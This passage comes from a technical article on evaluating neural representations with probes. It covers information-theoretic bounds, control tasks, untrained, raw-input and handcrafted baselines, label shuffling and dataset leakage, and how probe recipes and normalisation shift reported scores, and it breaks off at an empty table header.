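Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fit one model with the inputs and another with an empty input, then compare their average losses on held-out data. With a linear softmax, the second model only has to learn the class frequencies. The recipe then becomes

$$\text{usable information} \approx \text{label entropy} - \text{held-out cross-entropy of the probe}$$

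Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and the probe's held-out cross-entropy is 0.80 bits. The class entropy is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, so the estimate is 3.32 − 0.80, or about 2.52 bits, and the probe has removed 76% of the uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among $2^{0.80}$, or about 1.7, equally likely classes instead of ten. Most software uses natural logarithms and would report this cross-entropy as 0.55 nats, which is converted to bits by dividing by 0.693.

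A probe fitted to limited data is rarely the best member of its family, so its held-out cross-entropy tends to be too high and the estimate too low. The estimate can even be negative if the probe is confidently wrong often enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, the estimates had fallen to their lowest level, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had begun assigning lower probability to correct answers long before they began to get them wrong. For a linear probe, multiplying all class scores by a constant chosen on the validation set removes some overconfidence, and the probe remains a linear softmax.

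Xu and colleagues also proved a bound on the estimation error when the same sample is used for fitting and measuring. One term in the bound grows with the flexibility of the family, and the other depends on the number of examples and on how small the predicted probabilities can get. If the probe never gives a class less than 1%, this second term is 0.16 bits at 95% confidence with 50,000 examples, but 1.6 bits with 500. These are worst-case figures, so typical errors are smaller. For long vectors, mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate and has no comparable guarantee.

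### What accuracy alone implies

Many papers report only accuracy. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result of information theory, converts it into a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose we know the probe's guess and want to describe the true class. We first state whether the guess is right. If the probe's error rate is $e$, this takes at most $h(e)$ bits on average, where

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

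In the fraction $e$ of cases where the guess is wrong, we also have to name one of the other $K-1$ classes, which takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. The features can't leave more uncertainty than a guess computed from them, so

$$I(Y;Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - h(e) - e\log_2(K-1)$$

For ten equally common classes, the bound works out as follows.

| Accuracy | Mutual information is at least |
|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits |
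| 50% | 0.74 bits |
| 80% | 1.97 bits |
| 90% | 2.54 bits |
| 95% | 2.88 bits |
| 99% | 3.21 bits |

A point of accuracy raises the bound more when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 55% raises it by 0.17 bits, and going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.34. If 90% of tissue samples are healthy, a probe with 91% accuracy has learned almost nothing, and the bound is correspondingly small, at 0.03 bits.

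Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the mutual information, but the linearly usable information can fall below that bound. On the four XOR points, a linear rule with 75% accuracy implies at least 0.19 bits of mutual information, but the linearly usable information is 0. The rule gets three points right, but a linear softmax that makes the same predictions loses at least as much on the fourth point as it gains on the other three.

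### Why a low score does not show that information is absent

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Y) - I(Y;Z) + D$$

$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the probe's. It measures how badly the probe fits and is never negative, so a poor fit can only raise the cross-entropy. Apart from sampling error, a cross-entropy of 0.80 bits on ten balanced classes therefore proves that the features have at least 2.52 bits of mutual information with the label. But a cross-entropy of 3 bits might mean that the information is missing, that the probe is of the wrong kind, or that it had too few training examples.

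Sometimes the problem is how the researchers defined the classes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones. When the classes were instead "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and which colour is to move, so the features already contained the colour information, in a form much like XOR.

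The survey also lists cases where the features themselves are arranged in a curve. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a word's position in concentric layers, much like the two rings that a linear probe cannot separate. Other researchers recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

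### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

If a low score may only reflect a weak probe, the obvious remedy is a stronger one, and Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the best probe available, however complex. They saw probing as a way to estimate mutual information. Since $D$ is never negative, every probe gives a lower bound on that information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound.

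Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) warned that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from features that lose no information, so high accuracy would be weak evidence about the representation. Their remedy was to compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a task that has random labels. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it.

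Pimentel and colleagues' mathematics is correct. A probe can't predict the labels of new inputs well unless its features have information about them. The problem is their aim, as their own result about BERT shows. If all encoders that give different inputs different vectors have the same mutual information with the label, then better probes bring the encoders' scores closer together, and a perfect probe would rank BERT level with random vectors. They acknowledged this, concluding that we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the representation, and urged future work to focus on *ease of extraction*.

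Their experiments support the same conclusion. In eleven languages, they predicted each word's part of speech from BERT's vectors and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks as probes and kept the best. For English, the label entropy was 3.61 bits, and the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. In Turkish, for example, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. An ideal observer could not do worse with BERT, because BERT's vector reveals which word it belongs to and so includes all the information that fastText provides. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to limited training data. So even with probes this strong, the estimates partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

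A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the approach to measure the information available to a learner that starts with no knowledge of how features relate to labels and has seen a given number of examples. Processing the features can help this learner, and the features can even hurt it. With very few examples, it predicted labels worse from BERT's long vectors than if it had learned only how common each label was. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches usable information for the learner's family of predictors, or mutual information if that family includes the true probabilities.

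The argument for simple probes is that we want to know how easily class information can be extracted, but this doesn't determine how simple the probe should be. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that will use the features. Many networks end in a linear layer followed by a softmax, so a linear probe shows what that last layer could use. This is a good reason to use a linear probe on the features that enter the last layer, but not on the features of an intermediate layer that is followed by a nonlinear one.

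Another argument relies on symmetry. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that two models can give identical outputs for all inputs even though their last hidden layers differ by an invertible linear transformation and a shift, which the final layer undoes. A family of probes should therefore give the same results on both models. This requirement rules out kNN, but unregularised linear probes and polynomials of any fixed degree all meet it, so symmetry doesn't single out linear probes.

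Ease of extraction also depends on the number of labelled examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a constructed case. Each input is a string of random bits, and its label says whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the raw bits, and the other is a single bit that equals the label, say, 90% of the time. With few examples, the single bit is better because it gives 90% accuracy immediately. Once there are clearly more examples than bits in the string, a probe that can solve systems of equations finds the secret positions and gets every label right from the raw bits. The raw bits have 1 bit of mutual information with the label, compared with 0.53 for the single bit. But if there are at least two secret positions, a linear softmax can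 extract 0 bits of label information from the raw bits and 0.53 from the single bit, no matter how many examples it gets.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss that counts as success and reporting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue more generally that the research goal should determine how expressive the probe is. Someone who wants to know whether a hospital's anonymised embeddings still reveal a patient's sex should use the strongest probe available, since an attacker would. For comparing encoders, ease of extraction is the better target, because it is what distinguishes a trained encoder from a table of random vectors. The score is then an amount of information only relative to a stated probe family and number of labelled examples.

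### Splitting the probe's error into four parts

Usable information describes the best predictor in a family, as if labelled data were unlimited. A benchmark score also includes the cost of learning that predictor from a finite training set. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separate these costs for encoders trained without labels. They divide a linear probe's test error into four parts:

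- *Approximation error* is the error that would remain even if the encoder and probe were the best possible ones of their architecture.
- *Usability error* is the extra error from learning the features without labels, if this leaves the classes hard to separate linearly.
- *Probe generalisation error* comes from fitting the probe to a limited number of labelled examples.
- *Encoder generalisation error* comes from training the encoder on a limited number of inputs.

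Training new encoders for each part would take too much compute, so Dubois and colleagues use the same encoder throughout and change the images they fit and test the probe on. They need four error rates, and each part is the increase from one to the next. The percentages here are invented for illustration.

| What to measure | Error | Increase | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error of a network with the same architecture, trained with labels | 1% | 1 | Approximation |
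| Probe's error on its own training images | 11% | 10 | Usability |
| Error on images that the encoder was trained on but the probe was not | 23% | 12 | Probe generalisation |
| Error on test images, new to both | 25% | 2 | Encoder generalisation |

The second row serves as an estimate of the error of a probe trained on unlimited data. This is reasonable for ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but not for a small dataset, where a probe with thousands of input dimensions can memorise its training examples and make almost any features look usable.

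Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 encoders from seven years of research. Usability error was the largest part of the total error in the early years, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation error then became the largest. The encoders are now old, but the results still show that similar scores can result from different weaknesses. With all of ImageNet's labels, a wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV scored 76% and a large vision transformer trained with MSN scored 74%. With three labelled images per class, the SwAV model scored 37% and the MSN model scored 63%. SwAV's features were more usable, but a probe needed far more examples to learn from them than from MSN's.

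Two extreme cases show why improving one part often worsens the other. If an encoder gives every input the same vector, the probe performs equally badly on training and new images, so all its error is usability error. If the encoder gives every training image its own coordinate, a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly but learns nothing about new images. Changing the length of its vectors moves a real encoder between these extremes. Dubois and colleagues cut the features of a small vision transformer, trained with the MUGS method, from 1,536 numbers to 384. Accuracy with all labels fell only from 77.3% to 77.0%, while accuracy with three images per class rose from 49.6% to 57.9%.

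The decomposition also helps explain why masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, score poorly with linear probes even though they do very well after fine-tuning. Dubois and colleagues found high usability error in encoders of this general type. Their explanation is that such training preserves information about the input without making it usable by a linear probe.

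The estimates require the probe's training images to be among those the encoder was trained on. This excludes the common case of training an encoder on one collection and testing it on another, which may be why the decomposition seems to have been little used since. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes a simpler split, fitting a linear probe to a network's last layer of features to separate the quality of those features from how well the network's own classifier uses them.

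## How can one tell whether the representation or the classifier earned the score?

A probe's score depends on both the encoder and the classifier, and a classifier with enough dimensions or parameters can account for much of the score by itself. Researchers check for this by changing one part of the set-up, such as the labels, the encoder's weights or the probe's input, and measuring how far the score falls.

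### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

For two classes, a linear probe on $d$-dimensional features has $d+1$ parameters. If there are at most $d+1$ training points and they are affinely independent, the probe can fit any labels, including random ones, because giving each point a chosen score means solving a linear system with no more equations than unknowns.

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many labellings remain possible with more points. If $n$ points have no accidental alignments, the number of labellings that a linear rule can separate is

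$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

out of $2^n$. For four points in a plane, this gives 14 of 16. If the points form a square, the two exceptions are the XOR labelling and its reverse.

The share of labellings of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that are linearly separable equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin, so it drops sharply around $n = 2(d+1)$. With 768 dimensions, a linear probe can almost certainly fit random labels on 1,400 points. The chance is one half at 1,538 points and below 1 in 20,000 at 1,700.

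Medical datasets are often small enough for a linear probe to fit any labelling. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested REVE, an encoder for recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). One test used 65 people, 36 of them with Alzheimer's disease, and represented each person by a vector of 38,912 numbers, so a linear probe could fit any assignment of diagnoses to the training vectors.

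Scoring the probe on held-out people reveals such a fit. Zare reports *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random patient higher than a random healthy person, which is 0.5 by chance. The AUROC was 0.860 with the true diagnoses. Zare also shuffled the diagnoses and refitted the probe 100 times, and the average AUROC fell to 0.507. The standard deviation across shuffles was 0.114, so with this few people, a probe fitted to shuffled diagnoses can easily score above 0.6.

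Held-out scoring is less helpful when something that determines the label appears in both the training and test sets, as words do in text. A probe can learn each word's usual label from the training sentences and apply it to new sentences, so the features only have to identify the word.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures how well a probe can learn a table that assigns each word an arbitrary tag. The real task was to tag each word in a collection of news text with its part of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same tag frequencies as in the real task. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective wherever it appeared.

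The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can do this for any word in the training set, which makes high held-out accuracy possible. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

The probes classified features from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose word vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. The features came from the first of its two context-dependent layers, and the probes trained on about 40,000 sentences.

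| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large networks beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points on the control task, so their small lead on the real task may come from a greater ability to memorise. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task, so most of the larger network's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't help, and the selectivity of the network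 with one hidden layer fell from 4.5 to 4.1. A suitable penalty on large weights improved selectivity, as did training on fewer sentences.

The linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags, so even a linear probe can memorise a lot when it has thousands of weights and is trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled words.

Selectivity depends on how hard the control task is, so values from different tasks aren't comparable. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task attached each distinct word at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. With only three options to memorise, the network with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on the real one, for a selectivity of −0.7. A probe this flexible can't be used to show that ELMo has information about sentence structure, but the result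 doesn't mean that ELMo has none.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because the first layer is closer to the input, its features make it easier to identify the word, which helps with tagging. The probe's success on the second layer owes less to word identity. The first layer is still the better choice for someone who only wants accurate tags, since selectivity helps interpret accuracy but doesn't replace it.

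Control tasks have since become part of larger benchmarks. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, uses them to check linear probes across 208 language datasets. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of a word that recurs with the same label, so a control task for images needs another recurring unit, such as the patient or the camera.

### What accuracy on a control task depends on

The argument for control tasks assumes that the representation can't help the probe predict random labels, and that control accuracy therefore depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by replacing the weights of the language model GPT-2 with random ones. If it held, control accuracy should have stayed the same.

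They compared logistic regression, a small neural network and their own method, which trains a sequence of artificial input vectors to make the frozen GPT-2 output the label itself. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Probe | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
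| Small neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Artificial inputs | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell with every method, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity may mean that the probe memorises well or that the features make words easy to identify. The explanation of the ELMo result above relies on the second possibility.

Two reasonable controls also lead to opposite conclusions in this experiment. On the trained model, the artificial inputs had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8, which suggests that they learn the most by themselves. On the random model, their accuracy was barely above the 12.6% achieved by always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that they learn the least. Li and colleagues trust the second result. But a method that works through all of GPT-2's layers may be harder to train when those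 layers are random, so the result doesn't establish how much such a method could learn by itself on the trained model.

Another option is to keep the real labels and randomise the features. Pimentel and colleagues call this a *control function*. It measures how much better the probe does with the real vectors than with scrambled ones. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that this is nearly equivalent to a control task if researchers measure both in cross-entropy. Their proof applies the three-part split of cross-entropy described earlier to both tasks. If $C$ stands for the random labels, and $D$ and $D_C$ for the probe's misfit on the real and the random ones, subtracting the real task from the control task gives

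$$\text{CE}_C - \text{CE}_Y = I(Y;Z) + (D_C - D) + \bigl[H(C) - H(Y) - I(C;Z)\bigr]$$

If the random labels are independent of the features, $I(C;Z)$ is zero and the bracketed term is constant. The difference then measures the information about the real label, with an error that depends on whether the probe fits both tasks equally well. The error has the same form for the control function.

However, the random tags in a word-based control task are not independent of the features. Each word has a fixed tag, so features that identify the word also determine its tag, and $I(C;Z)$ is close to $H(C)$. The equivalence therefore holds for ideal randomisation, but only loosely for the control tasks researchers build.

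Experiments give only weak evidence that selectivity and the control function's gain rank probes alike. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in cross-entropy. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated at only 0.06 to 0.18. A more cautious reading is that all of these rankings are unstable.

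### Untrained encoders

Researchers can find out what an encoder's training contributed by running the same probe on an encoder with the same architecture and random weights. The untrained version often does surprisingly well. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's context-dependent layers with untrained ones, keeping its trained vectors for single words. A linear probe scored 96.3%, 0.3 points below its score on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was 20.6, against 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied much more on word identity when the layers were untrained.

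A control task shows how much a probe can memorise, but not how much it relies on memorising in the real task. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, tested this more directly by removing the test items that memorising could solve. In the Penn Treebank, the news collection that Hewitt and Liang used, 97% of the part-of-speech test items also occurred in the training data with a single label. On the remaining items, a linear probe scored 83.3% with trained BERT and 24.8% with an untrained copy. Based on the drops they report, the scores on the full test set were about 97% and 66%, so removing the easy items nearly doubled the gap between the two models.

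The remaining items are mostly new or ambiguous words, so 83.3% isn't an estimate of ordinary tagging accuracy. The filter also doesn't guarantee that the trained encoder will score higher. On the task of judging whether two words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked, the linear probe scored 64.5% with trained BERT and 63.1% with the untrained copy. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% and 80.1%, so training had made some information available that the linear probe couldn't use.

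Why can untrained features be so informative? Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general argument. Suppose each feature is a random nonlinear function $\psi_\omega(x)$ of the input, with random parameters $\omega$. A large class of smooth targets $z(x)$ can be written as a weighted average over all such functions, with weights $\beta(\omega)$. An encoder with $d$ random features supplies a sample of these functions, so a linear probe can approximate the full average by a sample average:

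$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

The expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of random features, $K$ bounds their size, and $R$ measures how complicated the target is. Doubling $d$ halves this bound. With enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth target, so its success doesn't show that the encoder has learned anything. But a complicated target may need far more features than any real encoder provides. The argument also shows only that good weights exist, and finding them may take many labelled examples.

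One simulation passes two hidden numbers through 256 fixed random waves and feeds the result to a small network. A linear probe then predicts the two numbers, a simple target, from the network's output. Because this is regression, not classification, the score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean). By a width of about 100 features, the probe scored close to 1 on an untrained network, as well as it did on one trained to output the two numbers.

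The trained and untrained networks still differed greatly. At a width of 1,024, the hidden numbers linearly explained over 99% of the variance in the features of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but about 20% in the untrained one. The probe used only this minor part of the untrained features. It also predicted less accurately from them outside the range of its training data, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 against 1.00 for the trained network.

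Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a recent self-supervised image encoder, on 10,000 drawn scenes in each of two visual styles. The probe, ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty), was trained to predict the positions of four people and two animals. With a fixed penalty, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 on features from the trained encoder and 0.33 on features from an untrained one. Choosing the penalty separately for each encoder by cross-validation raised these scores to 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the original gap had come from the fixed penalty.

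The scale effect described earlier for penalised probes causes this, because the untrained encoders' features had 14 to 29 times less variance. An untrained baseline is fair only if its probe is tuned as carefully as the trained encoder's.

Even with tuning, untrained encoders differ a lot. On the same scenes, an untrained ResNet-50 scored 0.95, slightly above the trained version's 0.93, so testing a single untrained architecture can't generally show how much a task requires learning.

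### Raw inputs and handcrafted features

Positions in a drawing are easy to recover from an image, so it makes sense to try a probe without an encoder. Kutluozen and colleagues ran one on the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels. The table compares it with DINOv3 on four sets of artificial or controlled images, with targets such as position, size and angle. All scores are $R^2$ with a tuned penalty.

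| Images | Raw pixels | Untrained DINOv3 | Trained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The trained encoder beats raw pixels only on MPI3D-realistic. On the drawn scenes, positions are harder to decode linearly from the encoder's features than from the raw pixels, although the encoder's $R^2$ of 0.91 would look impressive without that comparison. The pixel probe has the advantage of more inputs (3,072 against 768), but the encoder still has to beat it to show that training made a property linearly decodable.

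These results don't carry over directly to object categories, which depend on the pixels in a much more complicated way. For 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs, trained DINOv3 reached an $R^2$ of 0.39 and the untrained version 0.07. This comparison used a fixed penalty, so it may again understate the untrained encoder's score.

In fields with established measurements, handcrafted features are a stronger baseline than raw inputs. Zare compared five EEG encoders with 173 simple statistics per time window, such as the power in each frequency band. The task was to sort 1,187 Korean hospital recordings into normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. With the best of three classifiers for each set of features, the simple statistics had an average AUROC of 0.734, while the encoders ranged from 0.527 to 0.677.

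Training even seemed to hurt one of them, REVE, which scored 0.570 with its trained weights and 0.667 with random ones in a separate comparison that used a nonlinear SVM on features reduced to 50 dimensions. Training seemed to help REVE detect seizures in children with epilepsy, where logistic regression scored 0.793 on the trained model's features, 0.691 on the untrained model's, and 0.700 on the simple statistics. But a stronger handcrafted baseline with a more flexible classifier reached 0.739, and the 95% interval for REVE's lead over it ran from −0.4 to 11.2 points. Training clearly changed the features, but these results don't show whether it made them better than good handcrafted ones.

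### Labels that follow from the source of the data

A probe uses anything that separates the classes, including differences in how the data were collected. Zare trained a linear probe to predict whether an EEG recording came from the Korean dataset or a smaller one of 88 people. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five encoders. Reducing the features to 50 dimensions didn't change this, nor did balancing the datasets at 88 recordings each. The datasets differ in equipment, preparation, population and diagnoses, so the result doesn't show which difference the probe used.

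If a researcher took dementia patients from one of these datasets and healthy people from the other, a probe could appear to diagnose dementia perfectly by recognising the dataset. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because it breaks the link between label and dataset along with any real link to the disease. In Zare's dataset test, shuffling brought every encoder's score down to between 0.488 and 0.506. A fall to chance shows that the score depends on the labels, but not why the features predict them.

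A probe can also take a shortcut by recognising a patient whose recordings are in both the training and test sets and repeating that person's diagnosis. Researchers usually prevent this by keeping all of a patient's data on one side of the split. The Korean dataset doesn't identify patients, but its creators supply a list that removes 65 of the 237 test recordings because of overlap. On the remaining 172, logistic regression scored 0.717 with the simple statistics and 0.565 with REVE. The gap was about five points larger before the removal, so recognising patients may help a probe on simple features too.

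The same problem affects probes meant to detect whether a language model saw certain texts in training. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that several such tests compare older texts that were in the training data with newer ones that were not. The two sets differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate them without any access to the model. Braun therefore proposes measuring how much better a probe on the model's features separates the texts than their surface differences would allow.

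This correction adds uncertainty because the baseline is itself an estimate. When Braun recomputed the baseline over different random splits, it varied more than the quantity it was meant to correct. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the only apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Selectivity and a lead over an untrained encoder are also differences between two scores, so their uncertainty includes the errors of both.

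### A matched baseline: sparse autoencoders

Sometimes the question is whether a processing step between the encoder and the probe contributed to the score. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, converts the activations of a language model (the numbers in one of its layers) into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. If so, a probe should learn a new class from a few features, even with little or poor data.

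The raw activations might support the same score as these features, so a high score doesn't show that the autoencoder helped. The matched baseline is a probe on the raw activations, trained on the same examples and tuned just as carefully. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made this comparison on 113 two-class datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They chose conditions in which concept-like features should help most: few training examples, one very rare class, wrong labels, or test inputs that differ from the training inputs.

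The autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but with so many datasets and several methods, some wins will occur by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether a practitioner would get better results by having these probes as an extra option. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from a set of standard methods that included logistic regression on the raw activations, and then from the same set plus the autoencoder probes. Adding the probes did not consistently improve scores on the test data.

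Other apparent advantages disappeared with better baselines. Autoencoder probes that combined features from every word of a text looked promising next to standard probes that used only the last word, but a standard probe that also used every word did about as well. The autoencoder features contained information about the classes, but the raw activations already had it in a form that simple probes could use.

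### Which control answers which doubt

Zare accepts an encoder's lead only if the encoder beats the best handcrafted features by more than the statistical uncertainty, on data unrelated to its training data, and then beats both an untrained copy of itself and a control with shuffled labels. None of the leads on the six tasks met all these conditions. The condition on training data matters because the encoder with the highest AUROC for detecting seizures (BIOT, 0.875) had already trained on that dataset.

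Few studies need every control, since each one addresses a particular doubt.

| Doubt | Control | Result that favours the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The probe could fit any labels | Shuffle the labels and refit | The held-out score falls to chance |
| The probe can memorise labels for recurring words or other units | Control task | Control accuracy is far below real accuracy |
| The test set rewards memorising | Remove test items that memorising could solve | The lead over an untrained encoder remains |
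| The architecture is enough without training | Untrained encoder, with its own tuned penalty | The trained encoder is clearly ahead |
| The task is easy without an encoder | Raw inputs or the best handcrafted features | The encoder is clearly ahead |
| The label follows from the dataset, hospital or patient | Keep each patient on one side of the split, and score each source separately | The score holds within each source |
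| The encoder has already seen the test data | Compare its training data with the benchmark | The lead holds on unrelated data |
| An added processing step contributes nothing | The same probe on the features before that step | The step improves the score |

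## How far do choices in the procedure move the result?

These controls are informative only if every encoder gets a fair probe. Researchers choose how to scale the features, how strongly to penalise large weights, how long to train, which layer to read, how to merge patch vectors and how many labelled examples to use. Some of these choices change accuracy by a fraction of a point, and others by more than 25 points, a difference larger than the gap between most encoders.

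### Normalisation and training settings

*Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) swapped the published probe recipes of different encoders. The recipes for DINO and MoCo v3, both self-supervised methods, differ in batch size, learning rate and other details. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent under each recipe, first as published and then with batch normalisation of the features before the linear classifier. DeiT is the only encoder in the table that was trained with ImageNet labels.

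| Encoder | DINO's recipe | MoCo v3's recipe | DINO's, normalised | MoCo v3's, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.9 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.8 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| Mugs | 77.9 | 72.4 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| iBOT | 77.8 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| MSN | 76.6 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| MAE | 32.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 78.8 |

Without normalisation, the choice of recipe changed the self-supervised encoders' scores by 3 to 27 points and also changed their ranking. MSN ranked fourth of the six under DINO's recipe and first under MoCo v3's. With normalisation, scores differed by at most 1.5 points between recipes, and every recipe gave the same ranking, which matched the kNN ranking. The recipe probably matters without normalisation because a learning rate suits features of a certain size, and these encoders produce features of very different sizes.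 Normalising lowered scores by up to 1.1 points where the recipe already suited the encoder, a small loss given that the ranking no longer depended on the recipe.

Some newer protocols normalise by default. For example, Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) put a normalisation step before each linear probe in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*.

### Penalty strength and convergence

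A probe can also perform poorly because its penalty is unsuitable or its training stops too early. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) shows how this can look like an improvement in the encoder. The paper re-examines a method by Dani and Liebe that further trains the last block of a pretrained EEG encoder on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset, then fits a linear probe to detect seizures. On CHB-MIT, a public set of recordings from people with epilepsy, Dani and Liebe had reported that the AUROC, multiplied by 100, rose from 46.9 to 83.1 for the encoders BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod.

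The headline gains came from how the released code set up the comparison, not from probe tuning. The code loaded pretrained weights for the adaptation step only if the user set an option, and none of the supplied files set it. The "adapted" encoder therefore started from random weights, while the unadapted baseline used the pretrained encoder. For CBraMod, the probe also read a layer meant for reconstructing the signal, with dropout still on.

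Johny and Sankoorikal started the adaptation from the pretrained weights and fitted the probe to the encoder's own output. The gain was then −0.6 points for BIOT (95% interval −3.8 to 2.6) and 0.01 for CBraMod (−0.02 to 0.04). None of the configurations they tried reproduced the whole published table, so the released code may not have produced the original figures.

Probe tuning affects the smaller gains that remained in other tests. Johny and Sankoorikal repeated the comparison on CHB-MIT and on Siena, a dataset with 14 people and 47 seizures, using five rotations that each held out different patients. They first trained the probe with a fixed recipe of ten passes through the data. They then tuned it separately for each version of the encoder, searching the same 30 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, with up to 500 passes and a stopping point chosen on validation data. The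 table shows BIOT's gain from adaptation, in AUROC points.

| Data | Fixed recipe | Same search for every version |
|---|---|---|
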